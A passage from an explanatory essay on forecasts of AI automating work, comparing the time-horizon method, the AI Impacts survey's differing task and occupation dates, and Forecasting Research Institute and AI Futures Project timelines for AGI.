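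The method also assumes that AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. It therefore counts all the shorter tasks as automated, and leaves out the ones AI fails at and the work of checking and fixing its output.

The larger problem for a job like the bookkeeper's is that the remaining work is hard to automate for reasons other than its length. Nearly all her tasks take less than a day, so a one-day horizon would put the share close to 100%. Yet a call to a supplier who disputes a delivery may take her six minutes, and noticing an odd payment may take no measurable time. The method suits Tadepalli's question of whether AI research could accelerate itself better than it suits occupations where the hardest tasks are short.

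### What experts say about tasks and about occupations

Surveys ask experts for dates directly, without using a time horizon, but the unit of work still affects the answer. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The median date was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it was about all occupations becoming fully automatable.

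Taken literally, the two questions should have nearly the same answer, because if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Different standards don't explain the gap. Both questions were about machines doing work better and more cheaply than people, and about what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that one group happened to be more optimistic than the other.

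Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, didn't claim to know the reason, but suggested that it could be the wording or disagreement about how tasks relate to occupations. Someone who reads "task" may picture coding an invoice, while someone who reads "occupation" may picture a bookkeeper whom colleagues trust to notice things nobody asked about. If so, the researchers surveyed were answering different questions, and the later date partly reflects work that task lists leave out.

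The two groups also saw different material before the main question. Those asked about occupations had first given dates for several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficult cases. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. These differences could account for some of the gap, but the survey can't separate their effect from that of asking about occupations rather than tasks.

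The occupation date is also less stable than the task date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the median for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Such a large change in one year suggests that few respondents had a firm view about the early 2100s, and that the figure is better evidence of how people react to the word "occupation" than of when jobs will disappear.

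The Forecasting Research Institute counts an AI system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the institute's panel made in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

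Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. If that chance is included, an expert with these views would reach an even chance overall only when the conditional probability was 62.5%, some time after 2050.

The institute's definition of AGI is close to the AI Futures Project's definition of AI that can automate all white-collar work. The project's forecasters give such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both definitions cover essentially all office occupations and set the standard at or near the level of top professionals. The institute's panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, and its definition is somewhat stricter in practice because most of the panel has to agree that AI has met the standard. But reaching agreement is unlikely to take two decades, so most of the difference between the forecasts must come from what the two groups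 believe about how fast AI will improve, and from how much weight they give to progress on tasks that a computer can score.
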